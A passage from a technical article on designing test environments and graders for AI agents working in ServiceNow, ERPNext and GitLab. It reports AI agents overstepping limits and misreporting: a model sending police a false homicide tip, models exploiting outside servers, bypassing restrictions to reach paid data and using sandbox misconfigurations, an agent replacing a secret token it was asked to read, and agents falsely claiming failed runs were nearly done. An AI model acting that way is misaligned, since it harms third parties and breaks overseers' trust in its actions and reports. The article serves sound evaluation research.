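The drawback of a replica is lower fidelity, since it contains only the behaviour its developers thought to build. If a replica of ServiceNow let the agent write "High" directly into the priority field, an agent could pass with a request that would not work on the real product. Large companies also have hidden rules that make one change trigger others, as in *World of Workflows* (2026), and these are especially easy to leave out.

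A replica may also support only one kind of agent. EnterpriseOps-Gym provides tools but no web pages, so it can't test a web agent. REAL keeps the site's state in the browser, so a terminal agent has no server-side records to change. Bechard and colleagues argue for real applications because a fair comparison needs software that agents can operate through pages, tools and an API. A container of the real product is the best choice for such comparisons, if one is available. A replica makes more sense for training agents or for testing rare situations that would be hard to stage in real software.

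### Can outsiders repeat StarShell's ServiceNow reset?

Bechard and colleagues state that their environments, data and code are public in a GitHub repository and a Hugging Face collection. The collection, ServiceNow's *StarShell*, contains the three task sets and the documentation for the three platforms, but no image or snapshot of any platform.

This hardly matters for GitLab, because the study reused an existing container. An outsider can also install ERPNext, but would need the same starting records to get comparable results. ServiceNow is more difficult, because Bechard and colleagues say they restore the platform to a fixed snapshot before each task, but their description of the evaluation doesn't explain how this works for ServiceNow.

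Unless the GitHub repository supplies an image or access to a hosted instance, an outsider would have to load similar data into a Personal Developer Instance and write a clean-up script. Their agents would then start from a somewhat different state, and if their scores differed from the published ones, nobody could tell whether the agents or the platform caused the difference. The ServiceNow reset may be sound, but the public collection isn't enough to repeat it, and nearly half of the benchmark's tasks are on ServiceNow.

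### Five criteria for a test environment

D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, propose five criteria for environments that test agents on graphical interfaces:

- **Privileged verification:** the grader checks the software's internal state as far as possible.
- **Realism:** the applications look and behave like real ones.
- **Integrity checks:** a program confirms that every starting state makes the task possible, fits with the existing data and does not already contain the finished result.
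- **Sandboxing:** the environment has no outside dependencies and can return to any chosen starting state.
- **Variability:** the data, appearance and starting screen can change independently.

They rated ten existing benchmarks and their own, DigiWorld, which consists of 15 simulated mobile apps. The table gives their ratings for WorkArena, REAL and VisualWebArena, a relative of WebArena whose tasks involve images.

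| Benchmark | Privileged verification | Realism | Integrity checks | Sandboxing | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| VisualWebArena | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| REAL | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| DigiWorld | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WorkArena relies on the vendor's cloud, so its failure on sandboxing is hard to dispute. The "no" for integrity checks seems harsher, because WorkArena's reference solutions offer some assurance, although less than an automatic check of every starting state. D'Oro and colleagues designed DigiWorld to meet their own criteria, so its perfect score is no surprise.

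The last criterion exposes a weakness of resetting. If every run of a task starts from exactly the same state, an agent can pass by repeating actions that worked before. D'Oro and colleagues recorded a frontier model's successful runs and wrote a script of about one megabyte that repeated the same clicks and keystrokes regardless of what was on the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld's phone tasks, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time and the model 32.7%. On DigiWorld, where the starting state varies, the script succeeded only 6.9% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the model.

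The script can beat the model because it can be copied from a single successful run. If the model passes a task with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* recorded attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task that the model passes half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the platform always responds to the same actions in the same way, a script that replays a successful run will pass every time. The script's expected score is then the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* over all tasks, known as pass@*k*.

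A model's training data may include successful runs on the same tasks, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. This is a more practical worry than replay scripts, which few people would enter in a benchmark on purpose.

StarShell's ServiceNow tasks offer some protection against replayed recordings because each task type has ten seeds, but each seed still starts from a fixed snapshot. Replaying recorded API requests on a seed would probably work even better than replaying recorded clicks, since the requests don't depend on the page layout. The replay would fail mainly where a later request needs an identifier that the server generates anew in each run.

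An author who wants more protection can save several snapshots with different data, choose one at random before each run, and note the choice. The agent must then find the right record each time. But the expected result also varies, so the author has to store or compute one for each snapshot.

### Why the public internet is no substitute

Testing agents on real websites would avoid this preparation, but the author could not reset anything. In October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on what its Claude models had done on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known case. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide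 and had a police tip form. The model submitted a message claiming that it might have information and recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

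In a sandbox, the same mistake would have left one false record in a test database, and the next reset would have removed it. On the real site, Anthropic could not take the message back. A state-based grader would not have worked there, because outsiders can't query a police department's database. A page check might have passed the run, since the model filled in and sent the form.

The report also covers models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and bypassed restrictions to reach paid data. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour.

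Running the platform in a container does not by itself keep an agent off the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports several sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none led to a compromise of outside systems. Bechard and colleagues recommend blocking all network traffic from the agent's container except to the platform, and keeping the login credentials in a separate program that adds them to each request. Their own test setup did not yet do this, and put the credentials where the agent could read them. The platform needs similar limits, because a ServiceNow or GitLab instance with outgoing email enabled can send messages to real people even when the agent has no internet access.

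## Checking tasks that change records

State-based grading works best for tasks that create, edit or delete a record, because that change is what the user wanted. All 207 ERPNext tasks in the StarShell benchmark change records: 126 create something, 34 update something, 22 delete, cancel or disable something, and 25 combine several steps. At least 140 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks also change records, including 50 that involve filling in a form and 90 that involve placing an order.

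### Turning the goal into conditions

A slightly more exact version of the earlier task is "Create a high-priority incident for Ana Ruiz with the short description 'Laptop will not start'." The goal specifies the caller, the priority and the short description, and it implies that there should be exactly one new incident.

The author has to translate these values into the form ServiceNow stores. The caller becomes the ID of Ana Ruiz's user record, shortened here to `a1f3`, and the priority "High" becomes the code 2.

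The goal and the conditions can stop matching if someone edits one and forgets the other. To prevent this, *ERP-Bench*, a set of 300 procurement and manufacturing tasks on the business software Odoo, generates each task's instruction, reference solution and grader from a single specification. This keeps them consistent, although a mistake in the specification will appear in all three.

### A grader for one incident

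The whole check fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
expected:
    caller            = a1f3                     (Ana Ruiz's user record)
    priority          = 2                        (the code for "High")
    short description = "Laptop will not start"

before = all incidents
if any incident in before has all the expected values:
    stop: "invalid run, a matching incident already exists"

run the agent

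new = all incidents whose ID is not in before
if new is empty:
    fail: "no new incident"
if new holds more than one incident:
    fail: "more than one new incident"
for each expected field:
    if the stored value is different:
        fail: "[field] is [stored value], expected [expected value]"
pass: "one new incident with the right values"
```

The grader reads the incidents by sending a request to `/api/now/table/incident`, the address of the incident table. An agent exploring the table might add `sysparm_limit=5` to get only five records, but the grader must get all of them because the new incident might not be among the first five.

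Suppose the table starts with one incident for Ana Ruiz, INC0010038, about a printer. The grader then gives these results:

| Case | Sample data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | New INC0010042: `a1f3`, 2, "Laptop will not start" | Pass |
| Wrong field | New INC0010042: `a1f3`, 1, "Laptop will not start" | Fail: priority is 1, expected 2 |
| Duplicate | New INC0010042 and INC0010043, both with the right values | Fail: more than one new incident |
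| Record that existed beforehand | INC0010039 already has all three values before the run | Invalid run, so the agent never starts |

The last case is not the agent's failure. The author should repair the starting data and run the task again.

A grader that only checked for a matching incident before and after the run would pass the duplicate. It would also pass an agent that overwrote the printer incident's fields with the new values, destroying the printer report. Comparing record IDs catches both mistakes.

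The grader checks every new incident, not just those for Ana Ruiz, so that it can give more useful reasons for a failure. If the agent chose the wrong Ana, a search for Ana Ruiz's incidents would find nothing, and the grader would report "no new incident". With the broader search, the grader finds the incident and reports that the caller is wrong. If the platform creates incidents by itself, for example from monitoring alerts, the author can limit the search to records that the agent's account created.

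Updates are easier to check because the task author usually knows which record should change. The grader fetches that record by its ID and confirms before the run that the field doesn't already have the requested value. For a deletion, the record must exist before the run and be gone afterwards. An empty result can also mean that the query went wrong, so the grader should also fetch a record that should still exist. When a journal entry is cancelled, ERPNext keeps it in its table and changes a status code to 2, so a grader that checks that the entry is gone would fail every correct run.

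### The same check in SQL

One ERPNext task in the StarShell benchmark is to create a customer called Duck Place and several related records. A shortened version might read, "Create a customer called Duck Place in the Commercial group, and allow sales invoices for it without a sales order." ERPNext stores the invoice setting in a field named `so_required`. A value of 1 allows invoices without a sales order, although the field's name suggests that 1 would require one.

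This query counts the customers with the right name, and then those that also have the right settings:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS found,
       COUNT(CASE WHEN customer_group = 'Commercial'
                   AND so_required = 1
                  THEN 1 END) AS correct
FROM tabCustomer
WHERE customer_name = 'Duck Place';
```

The grader runs it before and after the agent works. Both counts must be 0 before the run and 1 after it.

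| Case | Before (found, correct) | After (found, correct) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Pass |
| Wrong field: `so_required` is 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | Fail: the customer has a wrong setting |
| Duplicate | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | Fail: two customers called Duck Place |
| Record that existed beforehand | 1, 1 | Not run | Invalid run |

Bechard and colleagues observed an agent making the wrong-field mistake in this table. It saw that `so_required` was 0, apparently concluded that the customer needed no sales order, and left the field unchanged. Agents that succeeded had found the field's label, "Allow Sales Invoice Creation Without Sales Order". Someone writing a grader could easily misread the field the same way. A grader that checked for 0 would pass every agent that overlooked the setting and fail every agent that got it right.

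The query is less informative than the incident grader. Its result doesn't show whether the group or the invoice setting was wrong, and if the agent typed "Duck Palace", the query would find no customer. A longer query could return the fields for the grader to compare one by one.

### How StarShell's graders work

For ServiceNow and GitLab, StarShell's graders make these before-and-after checks with Python programs that send API requests to the running instance. For ERPNext, they run SQL queries directly on the database. Each task comes from a template that defines the expected outcome, and the grader compares the stored data with that outcome. The ERPNext tasks come from 82 templates.

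The graders for these tasks check the resulting records rather than the agent's actions, so an agent can pass after making errors or fail after following the recommended procedure. In one task, the agent had to order a "Standard Laptop" with certain software options, including Adobe Photoshop. Without documentation, the agent sent two requests that failed because of misplaced quotation marks, then passed by ordering the laptop and its options in a single request. With access to ServiceNow's documentation, the agent followed the recommended procedure of adding the laptop to a cart and checking out. It received a valid request number, but the cart had not saved the software options, so the grader failed the order. A grader that checked only for a new laptop order would have passed both runs.

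WorkArena can also grade while the agent is still working. Drouin and colleagues gave each task a `validate()` function that returns a score, an optional message for the agent and a flag for whether the task is over. The agent can get a message about a small problem, such as an empty mandatory field, in time to fix it. But a wrong value in a saved record ends the run as a failure, according to the web-agent company TinyFish.

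An agent that saves the wrong priority and then corrects it would therefore fail on WorkArena but pass on StarShell. StarShell's rule seems fairer for most office work, since employees also correct their mistakes. But if saving a critical incident immediately wakes an engineer, correcting the priority a minute later does not undo the harm.

### UI-CUBE's test() function

The check can also run inside the application. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 226 tasks, 40 of them in simulated versions of business applications such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday. The applications keep their data in a JavaScript object, `window.app_state`. Each task has a `test()` function that reads this object, or an answer the agent submitted as structured text, and returns a success value and a message.

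For a time-off request in the simulated Workday, `test()` selects the submitted requests in the right date range and compares their days with the ones in the task. For a new card on a project board, it compares the title, assignee, priority and project.

This function runs in the browser but reads the data behind the page, so a renamed button or a new layout would not affect it. It needs no special account, and the developers decide how the application stores each value.

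The method requires a simulated application, though, because a real ServiceNow page has no single object that holds the platform's data. The developers wrote 2,000 to 4,000 lines of code for each application and typically 100 to 300 more for each task. Like REAL's websites, the simulated applications also have no server-side records for a terminal agent to change.

In Cristescu and colleagues' sample agent, the program checks for success after every step and stops the agent as soon as the check passes. The agent therefore doesn't have to recognise that it has finished, and can't spoil a correct result by continuing. Running the check only after the agent has decided to stop would show more accurately how it would perform at work.

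### Codes, labels and references

On a real platform, much of the work is finding out how the software stores each value. In ServiceNow's change requests, for example, a 2 in the impact field means "Medium", but a 2 in the risk field means "High". GitLab stores a project member's role as a number, with 30 for a developer. It is usually best to compare these codes rather than their labels, since an administrator may rename or translate a label.

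ServiceNow lists the codes in a table called `sys_choice`, sometimes under the name of a parent table. One of Bechard and colleagues' agents searched there for the impact codes of change requests and found none. It eventually found them under the general "task" table, from which change requests inherit the field. An author who relied on the first search might wrongly conclude that the field has no fixed codes.

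When a field refers to a record in another table, the grader should compare the record's ID instead of the displayed name, since two employees can share a name. BlinkOps' *create incident*, a documentation page for an automation product, shows a sample incident whose "opened by" field contains both the name "System Administrator" and a link ending in the ID of that user's record.

Sometimes the ID doesn't exist until the agent creates the record. One type of ERPNext task asks the agent to create a customer and then a sales invoice for that customer. The grader first has to find the new customer, and then an invoice that points to it:

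```sql
SELECT i.name
FROM `tabSales Invoice` i
JOIN tabCustomer c ON i.customer = c.name
WHERE c.customer_name = 'Duck Place';
```

Two separate queries, one for the customer and one for any new invoice, would pass an agent that billed somebody else.

Some entries on a form are not stored in the record itself. ServiceNow's *test steps form category*, a page about the company's testing tool, warns that the comments and work notes on an incident form "are not actual fields on the incident record". ServiceNow keeps these entries in a separate journal table, so if a task asks the agent to add a comment, the grader has to look there.

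### How closely the text must match

Exact comparison can reject good work here, as it did with WebArena's replies. An agent that adds a full stop to "Laptop will not start" would fail, though few users would mind. ServiceNow's own form test is case-sensitive and requires the exact value on the form.

Cristescu and colleagues are more lenient about differences that don't matter to the business. Their graders remove extra spaces, ignore capitalization and sort lists before comparing them, and some accept several ways of writing a number. In some classification tasks, the graders allow one mistake per set. That is reasonable if the right category is debatable, but it would be a poor rule for invoice amounts.

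Whether a check should ignore capitalization depends on the field. Ignoring it is harmless in a short description, but a password or file name may depend on it. A check written in SQL can also ignore capitalization without its author noticing. ERPNext normally runs on the MariaDB database, whose usual settings treat "duck place" and "Duck Place" as equal, whereas the same comparison in Python would treat them as different.

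### Fields that the goal leaves open

A grader should not require values that the goal never mentioned. The incident grader checks the priority but not the impact or urgency, because two combinations of them give a "High" priority. It also does not check the category, which the agent may leave empty or fill in sensibly.

But some values matter even though the goal doesn't mention them. If the agent created the right incident and then closed it, the grader above would pass the run, although nobody would repair the laptop. The author can fix this by also requiring the incident to be open. For a sales invoice in ERPNext, the author has to decide whether a draft is enough or the agent must also submit it.

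The WorkArena form tasks avoid most of these questions by stating every required value in the goal, for up to 26 fields. This makes grading simpler, but a real employee would rarely dictate 26 values, and an agent that can copy them into a form may still be bad at choosing sensible values by itself.

### When to query, and through what

Business software often finishes its work after the agent has stopped. Saving an order may start a background job that creates a delivery task a few seconds later. If the grader checks for the delivery task as soon as the agent stops, it will fail a correct run.

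The usual solution is to repeat the query every second or so until the record appears, up to a time limit. This isn't enough for a condition such as "exactly one new incident", because the grader might find one incident and pass the run just before a delayed job creates another. For conditions like this, the grader should wait until the background jobs have finished and then check once more.

Whoever writes the check must choose whether it reads records through the platform's API or directly with SQL. An API is often the only option for a cloud product, and it applies the platform's own rules about what a record contains. But it may leave out records that the grader's account isn't allowed to see, or return results in pages of limited length. SQL avoids both problems and can follow references between tables in a single query. But it requires an understanding of the vendor's database design,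 which may change in the next version, and the results won't include values that the application calculates only when it displays a record.

Running the same SQL query before and after the agent works can cause another error. By default, all ordinary reads within one MariaDB transaction return the data as it was at the first read. If the grader leaves the transaction open between the two queries, the second returns the old data, and every agent appears to have changed nothing. The grader can avoid this by closing the transaction after the first query.

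### Partial credit

An agent that creates an incident with the right caller and description but the wrong priority meets two of the three field conditions. The grader could fail the agent or award two thirds of a point.

All-or-nothing grading is harder to pass when a task has more conditions. EnterpriseOps-Gym averages 5.3 conditions per task, according to its Hugging Face dataset card. If an agent met each of five conditions 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). In practice the conditions are not independent, because one misunderstanding often makes an agent fail several of them.

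People also do badly under strict rules. In UI-CUBE, human testers who were new to the applications completed 97.9% of the simple tasks but only 61.2% of the complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues attribute this partly to long tasks in which one mistake invalidates the whole attempt, and partly to typing structured text by hand. Some of these failures therefore reflect the format of the test more than the difficulty of the work.

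Worse, partial credit can reward useless work. An incident marked "Critical" instead of "High" may send an engineer to the wrong job first, but a score of two thirds makes it look as if the agent nearly succeeded. An agent can also earn credit for doing nothing, because some conditions, such as the absence of a duplicate, are already true. A sensible compromise is to count only complete successes in the main score and save the result of every condition, so researchers can see whether an agent usually gets the priority wrong or never creates the record.

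### What the record can't show

A database query can confirm that the short description contains certain words, but not that it is useful. Suppose the goal were "Report Ana Ruiz's laptop problem so that a technician can prepare before visiting." One agent might write "Laptop shows no lights when plugged in; charger works on another machine," and another might write "Laptop problem." A search for the word "laptop" would pass both.

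Putting the exact text in the goal makes the task easy to grade, but the task then only tests whether the agent can copy. If the quality of the writing matters, a person or a language model has to read the stored text and judge it against written criteria, such as whether it names the symptom and invents no facts. That judgement is best reported separately from the database check, because a low combined score could mean either that the agent failed to create incidents or that it created them but described them badly.

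## Checking answers, navigation and session changes

Many office tasks leave no new record for a grader to find. The StarShell benchmark has 190 of these among its 330 ServiceNow tasks: 120 ask the agent to filter or sort a list, 40 to read a figure from a dashboard, 10 to look up a fact in the knowledge base, 10 to find a page and 10 to impersonate another user. On GitLab, another 55 tasks ask the agent to read or list something. In most of these tasks the user wants the reply itself, so the grader has to compare it with a correct answer, and the task's author has to decide where that answer comes from.

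### Stored and computed answers

Suppose the task is "How many open incidents does Ana Ruiz have?" In the snapshot, she is the caller on three incidents, one new, one in progress and one resolved. The task author counts two open incidents and writes 2 into the task file.

A month later, the author adds a new incident for Ana Ruiz because another task needs one, and saves a second snapshot. The right answer is now 3, but the check still expects 2, so it fails an agent that replies 3 and passes one that overlooks an incident and replies 2.

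A grader that counts the incidents itself would keep up with the data, but it can still count the wrong thing. An author who knows that ServiceNow's incidents have an `active` field might use this filter:

```
caller_id=a1f3^active=true
```

By default, ServiceNow keeps a resolved incident active until it closes, so the filter includes the resolved one.

| Source of the answer | First snapshot | Second snapshot |
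|---|---|---|
| Incidents that are new or in progress | 2 | 3 |
| Answer stored in the task file | 2 | 2 |
| Incidents where `active` is true | 3 | 4 |

Two employees could disagree about whether a resolved incident is still open, so the best fix is to reword the goal to ask for incidents that are "not yet resolved or closed".

A faulty query distorts results more when agents are likely to make the same mistake. Bechard and colleagues' prompt for the terminal agent on ServiceNow contains a sample request with `active=true`. An agent that copied this filter would reply 4 and match the faulty grader's answer, while a web agent that read each incident's status on the page would reply 3 and fail.

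The grader should also compute the answer before the agent starts. If the agent closes one of the three incidents by accident and then counts two, a query after the run will also return 2, and the wrong answer will pass.

Some answers are hard to compute because they exist only in text. For WorkArena's knowledge-base task, Drouin and colleagues had GPT-4 write an article around each of 100 facts, stating the fact in a fixed wording. GPT-4 then wrote ten versions of each question, with instructions on the format of the answer. They tested each question by giving it to GPT-3.5 with the article, and had GPT-4 improve any that GPT-3.5 got wrong. They tested with GPT-3.5 because GPT-4 might have answered its own questions correctly even when they were ambiguous. The task's author has to store these answers, but a program can still confirm before each run that the article contains the fact.

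Without a snapshot, stored answers can become unusable. *Web$hell* (2026) excluded some questions from WebWalkerQA, a set of questions about public websites, because some reference pages had become inaccessible and others no longer contained the evidence for the stored answer after the sites changed. That left 420 questions.

On a platform with snapshots, an author can store each answer with the snapshot and recompute it before every run. If the stored and recomputed answers differ, either the data or the query has changed, and someone should find out which before testing more agents. The author can also use the stored answers to regrade old replies after the platform is no longer available.

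### Where StarShell's answers come from

Although StarShell grades by platform state, it still has to match answers for questions and navigation tasks. Its grader extracts an answer or a URL from the agent's final message and checks it against what Bechard and colleagues call the "ground truth". They write that this tests the agent against the platform's actual state and does not rely on string matching alone.

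The paper doesn't specify whether the grader looks up the correct answer during the run or reads it from the task file. Its stated aim of replacing "hardcoded values" with checks on the live platform suggests a lookup, but it also describes the expected outcome as part of the task template. On a fixed snapshot, the two methods should give the same grades except on questions that depend on the date. The difference matters to anyone who changes the test data. The first places to check are the task files in ServiceNow's public collection and the grader code that the collection links to.

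Extracting the answer can cause errors too. A program that takes the first number in a reply correctly gets 3 from "Ana Ruiz has 3 open incidents" but wrongly gets 4 from "Of her 4 incidents, 3 are open".

### Order counts in WebArena Verified

WebArena Verified, the audited version of WebArena, avoids this problem by requiring a structured reply in JSON, a standard text format with named fields. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* demonstrates the grading on task 108, "Get the monthly count of successful orders 01/2023-05/2023". The agent must fill in four fields:

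- **`task_type`** is `RETRIEVE`, `MUTATE` (change something) or `NAVIGATE`.
- **`status`** is `SUCCESS` or an error code, such as `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` or `PERMISSION_DENIED_ERROR`.
- **`retrieved_data`** holds the answer, here a list of months and counts.
- **`error_details`** explains any failure.

In the sample run, the agent abbreviated two of the months. The grader normalizes months and numbers, converting them to a standard form, then checks whether they exactly match the stored answer.

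| Agent's reply | After normalization | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jan, 12 | january, 12.0 | january, 12.0 |
| Feb, 7 | february, 7.0 | february, 7.0 |
| March, 5 | march, 5.0 | march, 5.0 |
| April, 9 | april, 9.0 | april, 9.0 |
| May, 5 | may, 5.0 | may, 5.0 |

The agent passes, but it would fail if it gave a count of 15 for May, which `must_include` would accept. The grader has similar rules for dates, currency, URLs and coordinates. These rules can't resolve every ambiguity. For example, "03/04/2023" is in March in the United States and in April in most of Europe, so the goal still has to specify a date format.

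The status codes replace the "N/A" that WebArena expected for impossible tasks. An agent that gives up now has to give the right reason, so it is less likely to pass without attempting the task. But an agent that always reports `NOT_FOUND_ERROR` still reports the right code whenever the requested item doesn't exist.

The `task_type` field is meant to catch agents that misunderstand the task. If the user asks for data and the agent only opens the page that contains it, the original WebArena could pass the run because the agent reached the correct page, but WebArena Verified fails it. The drawback is that an agent could return the right data and still fail because it labeled its work `NAVIGATE`.

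An agent can also lose a point by writing invalid JSON. In ServiceNow's *Evaluation Results*, the example of an unreadable reply has the status "error" instead of "failure". Both score 0, but the separate label lets researchers count how many runs failed only because of the format. The result file also contains checksums of the grader's code and the task data, which are short codes that change whenever the files do. If an old run's grade changes, the checksums show whether someone has edited the code or the tasks.

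Agents' prompts also have to match these edits. The sample results for version 1.0.0-rc.1 have the fields `action` and `results`, while those for version 2.0.0 use `task_type` and `retrieved_data`. A prompt written for the earlier version could make a capable agent fail every task.

### Rewriting open-ended questions

A structured reply helps only if the question has a definite answer. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* describes two ways of rewriting goals. The milder one specifies a reply format without changing the work. For example, the original goal of Task 107 is to get monthly order counts from May to December 2022, and the revised goal adds that the agent should return a list with a "month" field and a "count" field.

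The other approach changes the question. One WebArena goal was "What are the main criticisms of this product?", with a request to extract the relevant sentences. The new goal is "List all review titles with 2 stars or below for this product." A program can check the titles exactly, but the task is much easier. The agent could pass without understanding the reviews, because it no longer has to recognise criticisms or decide which ones are important.

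The two questions can also have quite different answers. One reviewer may give four stars but complain that the battery dies by noon, while another may give one star under the title "Very disappointed" without naming a fault. A manager who wanted to know what to fix would learn little from the list of titles.

A task author could keep more of the original task by asking which of eight named faults at least three reviewers mention. People would label the reviews in advance, and the grader would compare the agent's list of faults with the list from those labels. The agent would still have to read the reviews, although choosing faults from a list is easier than finding them without one.

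### Dashboard figures

A dashboard displays values that the platform calculates from its records. If 25 of 111 incidents concern hardware, the share is about 22.52%, but a chart might show 22.5% or 23%. A web agent can read the displayed figure, while a terminal agent has to query the incident table and calculate the share. Bechard and colleagues report that this usually works, but that rounding, formatting or the chart's display rules can make the displayed figure differ from the calculated one.

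Rounding is easy to deal with. The goal can specify the number of decimal places, or the grader can accept any reply that rounds to the displayed value.

Larger differences between the chart and the table can arise when the chart leaves out closed incidents or combines small categories under "Other". This matters especially for the 20 dashboard tasks that ask for a highest or lowest value, because the smallest category in the table may not appear on the chart. If two categories tie, the grader should accept either.

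Whoever writes the question has to decide whether it is about the chart or the records. The answer to "What does the chart show for hardware?" is the displayed value, which the grader should compute with the chart's own filter and grouping. For "What share of all incidents concern hardware?", the grader should count the records, even if the chart shows something else.

GitLab has the same problem with commits, which are saved changes to code. Eighteen of the benchmark's tasks involve counting commits. GitLab displays totals that a terminal agent has to reconstruct from the project's history. A commit made at 11:30 p.m. in New York falls on the next day in UTC, so a question about a particular day should name the time zone.

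In the StarShell study, web agents did no better than terminal agents on the dashboard tasks, so differences between displayed and stored values probably don't explain most of the failures. But both kinds of agent failed most of these tasks, and their similar scores don't rule out that the grader rejected correct replies from both.

### Navigation and lists

Instead of checking where the browser ended up, as WorkArena did, StarShell's grader takes a URL from the agent's reply, so an agent without a browser can pass too. The same approach works for lists, because a ServiceNow URL can contain the filter and the sort order. This one opens the list of active incidents with priority 1:

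```
/incident_list.do?sysparm_query=priority=1^active=true
```

Several such URLs can open the same list. For example, the agent may put `active=true` first, or use a longer address that includes ServiceNow's navigation menu. The grader should therefore split each URL into its table, conditions and sort order and compare those, which is safer than comparing the URLs as plain text.

Alternatively, the grader can run the filter and compare the resulting records with the expected ones. This accepts any equivalent filter, but it can also accept a wrong one. If every priority 1 incident in the test data happens to be active, an agent that omitted `active=true` will still get the expected list. Adding one closed priority 1 incident to the data would expose the mistake. When the task is to sort by priority, incidents with the same priority can appear in any order, so the grader should check the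 order of the priorities, not the record IDs.

Grading by URL makes the wording of the prompt more important. Bechard and colleagues also tested an agent with a single tool for sending API requests. In its ServiceNow prompt, they asked for a URL with explicit filter and sort parameters whenever a task involved a list. They asked the web and terminal agents only for a link to the relevant record or page. A web agent that sorted the list correctly but returned a link without the sort order could fail, so the API agent may have had a small advantage on these tasks.

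A correct URL also doesn't prove that the agent opened the page, since it may have constructed the address from memory. For most users, a working link is as good as an open page, and the grader can confirm that the link works by opening it with the agent's account. It should also check the page's content, because a login page can return a success code.

To test whether an agent can use menus, the grader needs evidence from the browser. For the task "Open my todos page", WebArena Verified checks the recorded traffic for a visit to `/dashboard/todos`. Checks like this are a problem for agents that work through APIs. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares such an agent with a browser agent, and some of WebArena Verified's graders did not fit the API agent. The paper therefore combines WebArena Verified's revised goals with WebArena's original checks on replies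 and site contents, leaving 581 single-site tasks.

### Impersonation

A web agent can impersonate another ServiceNow user in two clicks. The change exists only in the browser session, so there is no business record for the grader to look up.

The grader therefore has to use that session to check who is logged in. After the agent stops, the test program should keep the browser open, request the current user's record through it, and compare the ID with that of the user the agent was asked to impersonate. If the grader uses its own login, the request will only return the grader's own account. An audit log might show that the impersonation began, but not that it was still active when the agent stopped.

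A terminal agent would have to save its session cookies and send them with later requests. None of Bechard and colleagues' agents worked this out. If one did, the grader would also need those cookies, and a check made only in a browser would fail a correct run. The task author could tell the agent which file to save them in, but this would reveal much of the solution.

Changing the task may be the fairer way to compare different kinds of agent. Drouin and colleagues explain that support staff impersonate users to diagnose problems. A goal such as "Can Ana Ruiz open the payroll report?" has a checkable answer, and an agent could find it by impersonating her or by reading her permissions. The new task would no longer test impersonation, so a company that needs an agent for that job should keep the original task and run it in a browser.

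### When a judge is still necessary

ServiceNow removed language-model judges from WebArena Verified because they can give the same reply different grades. A fixed rule always grades the same reply the same way, but if the stored answer is wrong, the rule will repeat the resulting grading error every time.

Some replies, such as a summary of an incident's history or an explanation of why a manager rejected a purchase, have too many acceptable wordings for a fixed rule to check. A language model is often the only affordable grader for these. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, describes grading WebArena answers by a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges. If each judge were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. But five copies of the same model tend to misread the same replies, so the real gain is probably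 much smaller.

Giving the judge better evidence may help more than adding votes. For the product criticisms, it could receive all the reviews and a list of the faults a person found in them. It could then answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply mentions the battery and whether it names a fault that no reviewer reported. The judge should preferably be a different model from the one being tested, because earlier studies cited by Gan and colleagues found that judges favour their own model's output.

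People still have to settle the cases that neither a rule nor a judge handles reliably. For example, if several different agents fail a question with the same answer, the stored answer may be wrong. Gan and colleagues' rules for human review are a useful model. Their reviewers recorded the evidence and the applicable rule for each correction, and flagged ambiguous cases for a second review. They also didn't accept an agent's notes as proof that it had finished, because agents in failed runs sometimes wrote that they were nearly done when a form was still unsaved.

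## Detecting changes the task did not ask for

The incident grader described earlier compares record IDs before and after the run, so it catches an agent that creates two incidents for Ana Ruiz. But it checks only new incidents. If the agent creates the right one and also closes INC0010038, Ana's older incident about a printer, the grader passes the run even though nobody will repair the printer.

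StarShell's graders can miss more unrequested changes, because they check that the requested state exists but not that everything else stayed the same. Bechard and colleagues acknowledge this and searched their agents' requests to find out how often it mattered.

### StarShell's audit of requests

The audit covered every request that tried to change data in 2,911 runs by terminal agents and 2,914 by tool-use agents.

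Bechard and colleagues looked for duplicates in ServiceNow's form tasks, each of which asks for one record. They count 200 such tasks for each kind of agent, which appears to mean 50 tasks run with four language models. In two runs, the terminal agent created a second record in the same table, and one of those runs passed (the pair of problem records mentioned earlier). The tool-use agent created no duplicates, but it had few opportunities because it completed only 2% of the form tasks, compared with 89% for the terminal agent.

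Some tasks ask only for information, so any change the agent makes is unrequested. On these tasks, the terminal agent sent a request to change something in 9 of 465 runs, and the tool-use agent did so in 2 of 466. The clearest case was a GitLab task that asked for the user's RSS feed token, a secret code that lets a feed reader fetch private updates. With three of the four language models, the agent tried to replace the token instead of reading it. Replacing it would cut off any feed reader that still used the old one. A grader that looked up the token after the run could accept the new one as the right answer.

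If these rates are typical, unrequested changes have little effect on StarShell's success rates. However, Bechard and colleagues give no similar counts for orders, updates or deletions, and a search for duplicate records would not reveal that an agent had edited the wrong existing record. Their tasks are also short and involve a single platform, so they expect side effects to matter more in harder tasks.

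The web agents could not be audited this way because their logs record clicks, and a click that submits a form looks the same in the log as one that opens a menu.

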